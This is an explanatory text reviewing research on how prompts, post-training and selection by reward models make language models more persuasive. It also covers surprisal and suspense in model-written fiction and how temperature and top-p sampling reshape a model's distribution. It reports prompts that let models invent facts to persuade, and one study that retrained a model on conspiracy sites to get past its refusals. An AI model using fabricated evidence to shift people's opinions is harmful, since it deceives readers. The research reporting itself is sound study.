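Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, measured only style. They define persuasive language as writing that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds. For each of 2,697 pairs of a short text and a model's rewrite, three people judged which version used more persuasive language and by how much. The researchers trained a scoring program on these judgements and applied it to rewrites of 200 new texts.

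All five models tended to make texts sound less persuasive when they were asked only to paraphrase them and the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) described a helpful assistant. When the system prompt described a tabloid journalist, Llama 3 usually made the texts sound more persuasive than the originals, although the request still didn't mention persuasion. The language also became more persuasive as the politician described in the prompt changed from centre-right to extreme right-wing. We would expect this from a model that predicts a mixture of writers, since tabloid and scientific journalists would paraphrase the same sentence differently.

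The reader's identity can also change the style. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that all 13 models tested used different persuasive language for men and women, in ways that matched familiar stereotypes. A predictor could learn these differences from how people usually address men and women, without any evidence that they make text more persuasive.

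The Oxford-led study *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persona also changes the text's effect on readers. GPT-4 wrote short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. Some prompts told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without openly revealing the party. The researchers measured the views of 4,955 Americans, most of whom had first read some of the messages.

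Having GPT-4 role-play as a member of the reader's own party did little to make its messages more persuasive. Compared with its ordinary messages, the role-played ones were 1.2 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when arguing for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The role-play may have been unconvincing, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

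GPT-4's ordinary messages did better than those of eight political consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against. But all eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4 had a clear advantage only on right-leaning messages, so the consultants may just have been worse at arguing for views they opposed.

### What changed people's minds

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) was an early comparison of how persuasive models' arguments were under different prompts. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, and people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. The first prompt asked for a compelling case, and the second told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer who uses classical rhetoric. The third asked for logical reasoning, and the fourth allowed the model to invent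 facts and sources.

The deceptive prompt worked best, and rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than reasoning and evidence. Anthropic also had models score the arguments, but the scores didn't correlate well with human judgements. Models at that time could apparently write persuasive arguments without being able to identify them reliably.

A later and much larger study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model, for nine minutes on average, and everyone rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The effect is the difference in final opinion from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

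The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the reader's moral values, point out that similar people agree, use techniques from parliamentary debates, or ask about the reader's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing). One described all the strategies and let the model choose.

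The most effective prompt told the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. So the models could produce more persuasive text than they did when simply asked to persuade, much as the letter-writing predictor could have written more factual letters. The comparison doesn't establish that the word "persuasive" caused the difference, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

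Conversations with more factual claims also tended to contain a larger share of false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others. A model asked for many facts may run out of ones it knows and continue with plausible claims, as base models do with birthdays.

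The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Anthropic's deceptive prompt may have succeeded because the two studies made different comparisons. Allowing a model to invent evidence may make it more persuasive than a prompt that asks for little evidence, but may add nothing to a prompt that already asks for a lot.

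### Imitating success and selecting for it

Every model in these experiments had some post-training, so none of the results comes from next-token prediction alone, but some comparisons in the *Science* study still provide evidence about it.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the reader | 0.43 |
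| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Selecting open models' replies by predicted effect | 2.32 |
| Selecting commercial models' replies by predicted effect | 0.63 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The fourth and fifth rows compare imitation with selection almost directly. To test imitation, the researchers trained two Llama models to predict about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. To test selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one the reward model scored highest.

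Imitation barely helped, while selection raised the effect of the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The small model's own samples already included the better replies, but the model didn't give them enough probability to produce them consistently. The weak result for imitation also fits the lottery example, since some conversations succeed because the person was easy to convince.

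But the test somewhat favored selection, because selection used about six times as many conversations and the judge was a much stronger model than the small Llama. Selection reduced the accuracy of the Llama models' claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in stages and tested its messages on 835 people. Next-token training on Anthropic's collection of arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to favour the more effective of two arguments added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

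The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained their model on conspiracy websites, because it refused requests to make text more persuasive. Training it on the arguments may therefore have made it argue normally again, and the researchers don't mention choosing arguments that had succeeded in persuading people. The comparisons between arguments came from the same collection, in which only three people had rated each argument. GPT-4 also did no better than neutral text in this experiment, even with a persuasive prompt and details about each reader, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies.

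The best evidence for the optimistic view of prediction comes from comparing models of different sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, none of them chosen for persuasion. Each tenfold increase in computation during initial training raised persuasiveness by 1.83 points. This training did not reward changing anyone's mind, so the larger models probably became more persuasive as a by-product of predicting text better.

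### Speed and volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that current models were more persuasive than elite human debaters, although one might expect a predictor of human text to be no more persuasive than skilled humans. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the models with 56 debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research in advance and earned bonuses for changing minds. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

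The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. When the researchers slowed the models down, limited them to human-length messages, and gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, the difference between the two groups was 0.0 points. The models' earlier lead therefore doesn't show that they had found better arguments than the experts. A program that writes ordinary arguments very quickly can have an effect in a live chat that no human writer in its training text could have had.

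Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to the number of factual claims the models made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 when the researchers limited them. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well ($R^2=0.89$). However, coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6 per conversation. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited models with fewer than half as many claims, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

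The models' effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models urged people to sign real petitions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. A prompt that asks for "persuasive" text doesn't specify which effect the user wants, and the best text for one may work poorly for the other.

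## Asking a predictor for surprising text

A request for surprising text is compatible with next-token prediction, even though log loss rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever comes next. People wrote the text it learns to predict, and some of that text is surprising. Text generated by a perfect predictor would therefore surprise readers about as often as human writing does. If a model's stories are blander than that, something other than the objective itself must explain the difference.

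### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a text under a model is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In the example where 70% of texts continue with A and 30% with B, a model with the correct probabilities gives A a surprisal of 0.36 nats and B 1.20 nats. The model's entropy is the average surprisal of its own samples, here $0.7\times 0.36+0.3\times 1.20\approx 0.61$ nats. Researchers often instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal per token.

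A language model that samples from its learned distribution almost never writes the most probable text. Suppose that at each of 100 positions a model gives an obvious word 90% probability and a less obvious one 10%. The most probable text uses the obvious word every time. Its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000, and its surprisal is 10.5 nats. A typical sample contains about ten of the less obvious words and has a surprisal of about 32.5 nats. A program can choose the most probable word every time, but the training objective doesn't require it.

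### Surprises and twists

If the last word of a murder mystery is "carburettor", its surprisal is very high, but the reader learns nothing about the murder. *QUIET* (2026), a test of creative writing, avoids token-level surprisal because surprisal mostly reflects how rare the wording is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), people judged whether expressions were creative. High perplexity helped predict their judgements, but about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and the vast majority of the expressions with very unusual wording weren't judged creative.

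A good twist is improbable beforehand and makes sense afterwards. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the narrator is the murderer. His account contains all the clues, but most readers trust him. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) uses this novel to define a fair mystery mathematically. It represents a reader by the probability they give each suspect at each point in the story. A fair mystery misleads a reader who follows only the obvious clues, but a reader who draws every possible inference could solve it.

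The made-up numbers below show the difference for a story with five suspects. The first column is the probability an ordinary reader assigns to the real culprit just before the revelation, and the second is the probability the same reader would assign after reviewing the clues.

| Ending | Before the revelation | In hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 80% (0.2 nats) | 95% (0.1 nats) |
| Arbitrary | 2% (3.9 nats) | 5% (3.0 nats) |
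| Fair twist | 2% (3.9 nats) | 90% (0.1 nats) |

Wagner and colleagues prove that surprise and coherence trade off under any single reading of a story, so a story can have both only if the reader's interpretation changes. Surprisal measures only how unexpected the text is, so it can't distinguish a fair twist from an arbitrary ending. Many of the model-written stories they tested were surprising or coherent, but even strong models had difficulty combining the two. People also rated real detective stories much higher than generated ones for fairness, coherence and enjoyment.

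One possible reason is that a human author usually knows who did it, whereas a base model halfway through a mystery has a range of possible murderers and no settled one. The model is in the same position as the many writers who have supplied endings for *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Charles Dickens died before finishing. In principle, a perfect predictor would still name a culprit who fitted its own clues about as often as human authors do, because clues and culprits go together in human mysteries. In practice, the model has to work out at the end what a chair moved many chapters earlier implies.

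*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests generating several complete plots and keeping the one whose ending is both surprising and inevitable, which ordinary generation doesn't do. It also points out that raising the temperature makes the words more surprising, but not necessarily the story.

### Whether prediction makes text bland

Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's. The average surprisal under the model is

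$$\underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{model's own samples}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{human text}}$$

where $H$ is entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss that comes from using $q$ when the truth is $p$, and it is zero only if the two are the same. If the model matches human writing exactly, both expressions equal $H(p)$ and there is no gap. A gap therefore shows that the model and the human text don't match, and prediction as such doesn't produce one.

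The 70/30 example shows that an inaccurate model can err in either direction.

| Probability the model gives A (truth: 0.7) | Surprisal of its own samples | Surprisal of human text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.35 |

The argument requires that $p$ describe the same population of text the model learned to predict. Stories accepted by a magazine may not meet this condition, because editors reject most of what they receive. Many people could have written the first paragraph of an accepted story, and most of them would have continued it less well. A perfect predictor would account for all of those possible writers, so it might assign lower probability to the accepted stories than to its own samples. In this limited sense, prediction does lead to more ordinary text than a user hoping for outstanding fiction wants.

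Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared entropy with log loss in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one test, each model received a writing prompt from Reddit and the first 128 tokens of a story a person had written in response. The models continued the story at temperature 1, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Their entropy was much higher than their log loss on the human stories, and the difference grew as the text got longer. These base models therefore produced text that was too surprising.

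Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally samples a rare token that it has hardly learned how to continue, which derails the text that follows. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported rising entropy in GPT-2. Larger models are barely better at avoiding this rise in stories. Theory predicts that reducing the error tenfold for such text would take ten billion times as much data. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and some of the largest models ended up with too little entropy.

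### Measuring the gap in fiction

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, got a very different result. Sui used short stories from *The New Yorker* and stories that skilled writers wrote in workshops. Each of 28 models received a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. The same model then computed the surprisal of its own sentence and of the author's, which was the same length. The author's sentence typically had 2.03 to 3.90 times the surprisal of the model's, depending on the model.

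The ratio was between 2.07 and 2.33 for base models, and usually higher for models trained to follow instructions or to reason before answering. For example, instruction tuning raised it from 2.21 to 3.90 for Google's Gemma 3 4B on the *New Yorker* stories. It hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small.

Human writing can have two or three times the surprisal of a model's own samples without being two or three times as varied. Suppose human writers choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, while a model does the reverse. Both are equally varied, with an entropy of 0.33 nats, but human text has an average surprisal of 2.08 nats under the model, more than six times that of the model's own samples. Those samples are drawn from the same probabilities used to measure surprisal, so they tend to score lower than text by writers with different habits.

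Sui tried to control for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence. For a sentence with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ln q(t_i\mid\text{story},t_{<i})-\ln q(t_i\mid t_{<i})\bigr]$$

A rare word lowers both terms, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of unusual vocabulary. Human sentences had lower PMI than the models' in every comparison, which suggests that human writers depart further from what the story leads the model to predict. The model's own sentences keep some advantage from self-scoring, because the model used the first term's probabilities to choose them, although Sui argues that the subtraction cancels this advantage.

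In a further check, Llama 3.1 8B scored sentences by four other post-trained models along with the human ones. The table compares those models' results across both sets of stories.

| | Each model scores its own text | Llama scores all the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human surprisal divided by the model's | 3.20 to 3.90 | 1.02 to 1.16 |
| Human PMI minus the model's (nats per token) | −2.20 to −1.48 | −0.83 to −0.42 |

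Most of the difference in surprisal disappears with an independent scorer, and the difference in PMI shrinks by more than half for every model. Both differences remain in the original direction, so the human sentences were somewhat less predictable, but the figure of two to four times mainly reflects each model's familiarity with its own writing.

The results for base models conflict. Cao and colleagues also used each model to score its own text, and found that human stories had much less surprisal than the models' samples, whereas Sui found that they had about twice as much. Sui compared medians for single sentences of professional fiction, and had exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Cao and colleagues used averages over long passages by forum users. The longer passages may explain part of the disagreement, since the surprisal of the models' text rose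 as it got longer, but none of these differences obviously accounts for Sui's factor of two. It therefore isn't clear that base models write blander fiction than people do.

There is better evidence that post-training makes stories more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write very short stories, and scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. Stories from the post-trained versions had 7–9% less surprisal per token than those from the base version in one family, and 24–25% less in the other. They also found that the same stories tend to be predictable to post-trained models from different families. The Llama model that Sui used as an independent scorer was post-trained, so shared style may explain part of even the small remaining gap.

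Human text can be less predictable than model text without being less coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models wrote stories about the same sequences of film images. The human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 under the model Qwen3-VL, while those by other models had between 3.1 and 4.3. The human stories also scored higher on a combined measure of coherence (0.50, against 0.32 to 0.45 for the models). Part of the perplexity gap may come from the task, since the people kept less closely to what the images showed.

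Sui also tested whether less predictable sentences are better, scoring sentence quality with a program trained on experts' preferences. The correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model-written text. A correlation of 0.1 means that surprisal accounts for only about 1% of the variation in quality. In about a third of the comparisons, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprisal.

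### Forecasting the ending

A story can have unusual sentences and an obvious plot, so *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard the ending is to guess. At points throughout each story, one model read the text so far and described 100 possible endings. A second model judged whether each description matched the actual ending. The researchers use the share of wrong guesses as a measure of narrative tension.

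| Stories | Failed forecasts, whole story | Failed forecasts, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Writing workshops | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur website | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

Over their full length, the models' stories are almost as hard to predict as the amateurs'. The difference is larger near the end, when the models' stories have usually revealed what will happen. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and goes up to her flat. After 91% of the story, 45 of 100 forecasts about the two of them were still wrong.

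The forecaster is also a language model, so it may guess other models' plots more easily than a person would. In a small test with human readers, five experts in the humanities rated the tension in six generated stories. Their average ratings correlated with the share of failed forecasts at 0.66, which isn't statistically significant with so few stories ($p=0.156$). Three of the experts also checked 600 of the judge's decisions. Near the ends of stories, they agreed with one another noticeably more than with the judge, which makes the figures for the last fifth less certain. Sui and colleagues regard unpredictability as necessary for tension but not sufficient, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict.

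### Asking for suspense

Like "persuasive", the word "twist" in a prompt makes a model more likely to produce text that people describe that way, which presumably includes many stories that turn out to be a dream. A stock twist may have surprised its first readers, but someone who has seen it often will expect it. Wagner and colleagues allow for this in their theory, in which a reader who knows a storyteller's habits can identify the culprit even without enough clues.

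*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions help. Models continued human stories and stand-up comedy routines, and another model rated the suspense or humour of each segment from 0 to 100. The aim was for these ratings to rise and fall as they did in the human originals. With ordinary prompts, one model put a punchline in nearly every segment of a comedy routine, whereas the comedian alternated between setting up jokes and delivering them. A more explicit prompt told the models to let suspense or humour vary naturally, build up to peaks and include quieter passages. The table gives the average distance from the ratings of the human originals, using the closest of ten attempts for each story.

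| Writer and type of text | Ordinary prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, suspense | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5, humour | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, suspense | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, humour | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The explicit prompt did slightly worse in all four cases, though the differences are within the margin of error. Further training on human stories and routines sometimes brought the ratings closer to the originals, but reduced coherence by up to 30%.

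Li and colleagues had more success when they separated predicting the reader's response from writing the text. They trained a small model to predict how suspenseful or funny the next segment of a human text would be. A larger model then wrote six versions of the segment to match that prediction, and the program kept the version whose rating came closest. This reduced the error by 12–35% and largely preserved coherence. The ratings again come from a model. When two continuations differed by more than 20 points, the model and a majority of five people agreed on which was closer to the original 82.5% of the time for suspense and 72.2% for humour. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the methods directly, because readers disagree so much that a reliable answer would have been too expensive.

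A prompt can help more if it supplies a plan. Sui and colleagues had a model break down an admired short story into seven steps, adapt them to a new idea, and decide what to reveal or withhold at each step before writing. With this procedure, the share of failed forecasts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, close to the figure for *The New Yorker*. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 69.4% to 74.0%, which was not a significant change. The final prompt also asked for sustained tension, but the plan had already specified how to create it, and the researchers have not yet tested which parts of the procedure matter most. But in the last fifth of Sonnet's planned stories, 66% of the forecasts were right, compared with 39% for *The New Yorker*.

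## What sampling temperature does to the learned distribution

Temperature is a number that the sampling program uses to flatten or sharpen the model's probabilities before it draws each token. Someone who finds a model's stories too predictable can try raising it without retraining the model. But temperature adds no information about what the prompt asks for, so whether changing it helps depends on how the model already ranks good and bad continuations.

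### The formula

If the model gives a token probability $p(\text{token})$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws that token with probability

$$p_T(\text{token})=\frac{p(\text{token})^{1/T}}{\sum_{v}p(v)^{1/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing every logit by $T$ has the same effect. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is:

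| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 2.7 |

The last column is 1 divided by the chance that two independent draws match, which for $n$ equally likely tokens is $n$.

At a temperature of 1, the formula leaves the learned distribution unchanged, and users see samples from it. At any other temperature, the samples come from an altered distribution, although the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the program almost always picks the most probable token. At very high temperatures, it picks almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

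In the 70/30 example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of A from 70% to 84%, and a temperature near 0 gives A every time. This makes the output more accurate if A is true, but less accurate if A is a common misconception.

Persuasive essays that open with a concession made up 3% of the total. If the first word settles which kind of essay follows, a temperature of 0.5 lowers their share to 0.1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 15%. No temperature can raise it above half. The user also can't flatten the distribution for the first word alone, because the same setting applies to every later choice in the essay, including those that decide spelling and grammar.

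A temperature slightly below 1 can make an imperfect model's output more like human text, for example with the base models whose stories Cao and colleagues found too surprising. The lower temperature makes odd tokens rarer, but also good unusual words.

### Who can still set it

Several commercial models no longer accept a temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took either a temperature or a top-p value (a cut-off for unlikely tokens), but not both, according to Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5 supports neither, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter silently ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7, so a user could set a temperature of 0.2 and wrongly attribute the results to it. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer using Anthropic's own interface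 reported that any non-default value produces an error there.

OpenAI has restricted the setting as well. In the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user reports, quoting an error message, that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept other values only with reasoning switched off. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines control the sampling program, so they can choose any temperature. Most of the evidence on what temperature does comes from open-weight models.

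### What no temperature can do

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove several limits on temperature. They treat whole texts as the options, but the same proofs apply to the possible next tokens at a single step, which is where the usual setting acts. The main one follows from the ratio between any two options $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)}=\frac1T\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

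Changing the temperature multiplies the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities by the same positive number. This can shrink or stretch the differences, but a token that was less likely than another stays less likely at every temperature.

The example has six options. A user who wanted the probabilities in the first row below could not get them at any temperature, because the model ranks the fifth and sixth options near the bottom.

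| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Model at $T=1$ | 50% | 25% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Model at $T=1.5$ | 39% | 24% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

The effective number of choices is 4.0 for the target and 3.0 for the model at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the model's number to 4.0. The two distributions would then match perfectly on a test that measured only diversity, even though the model still gives the last two options 12% of the probability and the target gives them 55%.

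Temperature also can't add an option that has zero probability, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Real networks give nearly every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice whether a very unlikely option appears depends on how many samples a user draws. If all such options together have a probability of one in a million after the temperature change, a thousand samples have at most a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

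At every temperature, sampling adjusts a brilliant continuation and a nonsensical one in the same way if they have the same probability. Skobelev and colleagues write that the transformation contains "no validity signal". A higher temperature may happen to help good options more than bad ones, but nothing in the formula ensures this.

### Why nonsense takes over

Bad options outnumber good ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a common word and 9% to a rarer but equally good one, then spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense in context.

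| Temperature | Common word | Rarer good word | All the nonsense together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 79.6% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| 1.5 | 43.7% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 2.7% | 88.9% |

There are ten thousand nonsense tokens, each with a starting probability of one in a million. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability, which raises each nonsense token to one in a thousand before rescaling. As the temperature rises, the probability of the rarer good word peaks at about 12% and then falls, so a user who keeps raising it to see that word more often eventually sees it less.

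Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this rise and fall with two measures. Precision is roughly the share of a model's output that people could plausibly have written, and recall is roughly the share of human text that the model covers. For texts of $L$ tokens, they prove that

$$\text{precision}\le\frac{|S|}{V^{L}}\;e^{ZL/T}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of texts people could write, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $Z$ is the largest gap between any two of the model's logits. Recall obeys a similar bound. At very high temperatures the exponential approaches 1, which leaves only the share of all token sequences that are acceptable text, and that share is minuscule. At ordinary temperatures the exponential can be so large that the bound rules nothing out.

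Verine and colleagues also work through a simplified case exactly. In that case, precision falls as the temperature rises, while recall commonly rises at first, peaks, and eventually settles below its value at temperature 1. They advise developers to train a model for wide coverage and let users lower the temperature when they need precision, because raising the temperature of a narrow model doesn't reliably widen its coverage. Log loss already encourages coverage, and they report that reweighting the loss to encourage it further improved recall in most of their experiments.

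### Cutting off the tail

Sampling programs often discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. The common rules all keep the most probable tokens, but they differ in where they set the cutoff.

| Rule | What it keeps | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens | The number of good tokens hardly varies |
| Top-p | The smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ | The good tokens have a steady share of the probability |
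| Min-p | Every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | The good tokens stay within a steady ratio of the top one |

In the example with 10,000 nonsense tokens, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the two good words and removes all the nonsense tokens. Raising the temperature to 2 afterwards would give the rarer word a probability of 24%. This works only because both good words are more probable than any of the nonsense tokens.

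In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models rank tokens this neatly. They added different candidate next tokens to a partly written text and had the model finish each version by always choosing the most probable token. A second model then judged whether the result was acceptable. In a story written by Qwen3.5-35B, good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. A cut-off near the top let in bad tokens, and lowering it as far as the 80,000th token kept adding good ones.

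A rule that only chooses where to cut off the ranking can't separate tokens ranked in that order. The losses also multiply over a text. If a cut-off removes a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the good texts remain reachable. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better on average, but they didn't reliably recover more of the good ones when at least 80% of the kept tokens had to be good.

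To measure the resulting loss of diversity, Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the ordinary rules with a filter that kept only the tokens judged good. The filter acted on only the first two steps, after which the model continued normally. They tuned the temperature and cut-off of each ordinary rule to give the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of the outputs valid.

| Method | Diversity of meaning (higher is more diverse) | Overlap in wording (lower is more diverse) |
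|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows which tokens are good | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The scores varied a lot from case to case, with spreads of 0.11 to 0.15 for diversity of meaning, so the order of the ordinary rules is uncertain. But knowing, at only two steps, which tokens were good gave the highest average on both measures. This supports the view that models contain usable alternatives that ranking rules miss.

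### When the ranking is right

Sometimes a model ranks all the good options first but gives them very uneven probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens first when asked to name a random US state. A sampling rule given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved full validity and full diversity by keeping exactly those tokens and using a high temperature to even out their probabilities. None of the ordinary rules achieved both, because none cut off the ranked list in the right place.

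Without a cut-off, a user has to choose between validity and diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a model that ranks every valid token above every invalid one, with probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each token to the next. If at least $1-\epsilon$ of its output is valid, then

$$\text{diversity}\le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps with more than one valid choice, and diversity is the effective share of the valid texts that the model covers. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, $c(\epsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$, because excluding nearly all the invalid tokens requires a temperature so low that the top token gets nearly all the probability. This loses at least half the diversity at each of the $m$ steps. After ten such steps, the model effectively covers about one valid text in a thousand.

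They then asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for random strings of two, three or four digits and calculated the exact probability of every valid answer. A few strings were far more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made rare strings more common, but it increased the probability of invalid output even more, and the trade-off was worse for longer strings.

This definition of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable. That suits a user who wants a random number, but next-token prediction doesn't train a model to do it. People making up random numbers favour some digits over others, so even a perfect predictor of human text would score below the maximum for diversity. Some of the unevenness may therefore be accurate prediction of human choices, and some comes from post-training. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, although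 people mention other cities more often.

### Sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature doesn't make the most probable texts more common in every case, because the formula acts on one token at a time. A different method raises the probability of each complete text $x$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales once at the end:

$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y}p(y)^\alpha}$$

This is the power distribution, which resembles sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ but differs from it whenever the first token affects how uncertain the rest of the text is.

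Suppose a model can write only three texts: "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. At $\alpha=2$, the power distribution gives them weights of $0.44^2\approx 0.194$, $0.28^2\approx 0.078$ and $0.078$, so it starts with "a" 55% of the time. Token-level sharpening at $T=0.5$ compares only the first letters, which have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. It starts with "a" with probability

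$$\frac{0.44^2}{0.44^2+0.56^2}\approx 0.38$$

| | Whole-text sharpening starts with "a" | Token-level sharpening starts with "a" |
|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 44% | 44% |
| $\alpha=2$, or $T=0.5$ | 55% | 38% |
| $\alpha=4$, or $T=0.25$ | 75% | 28% |

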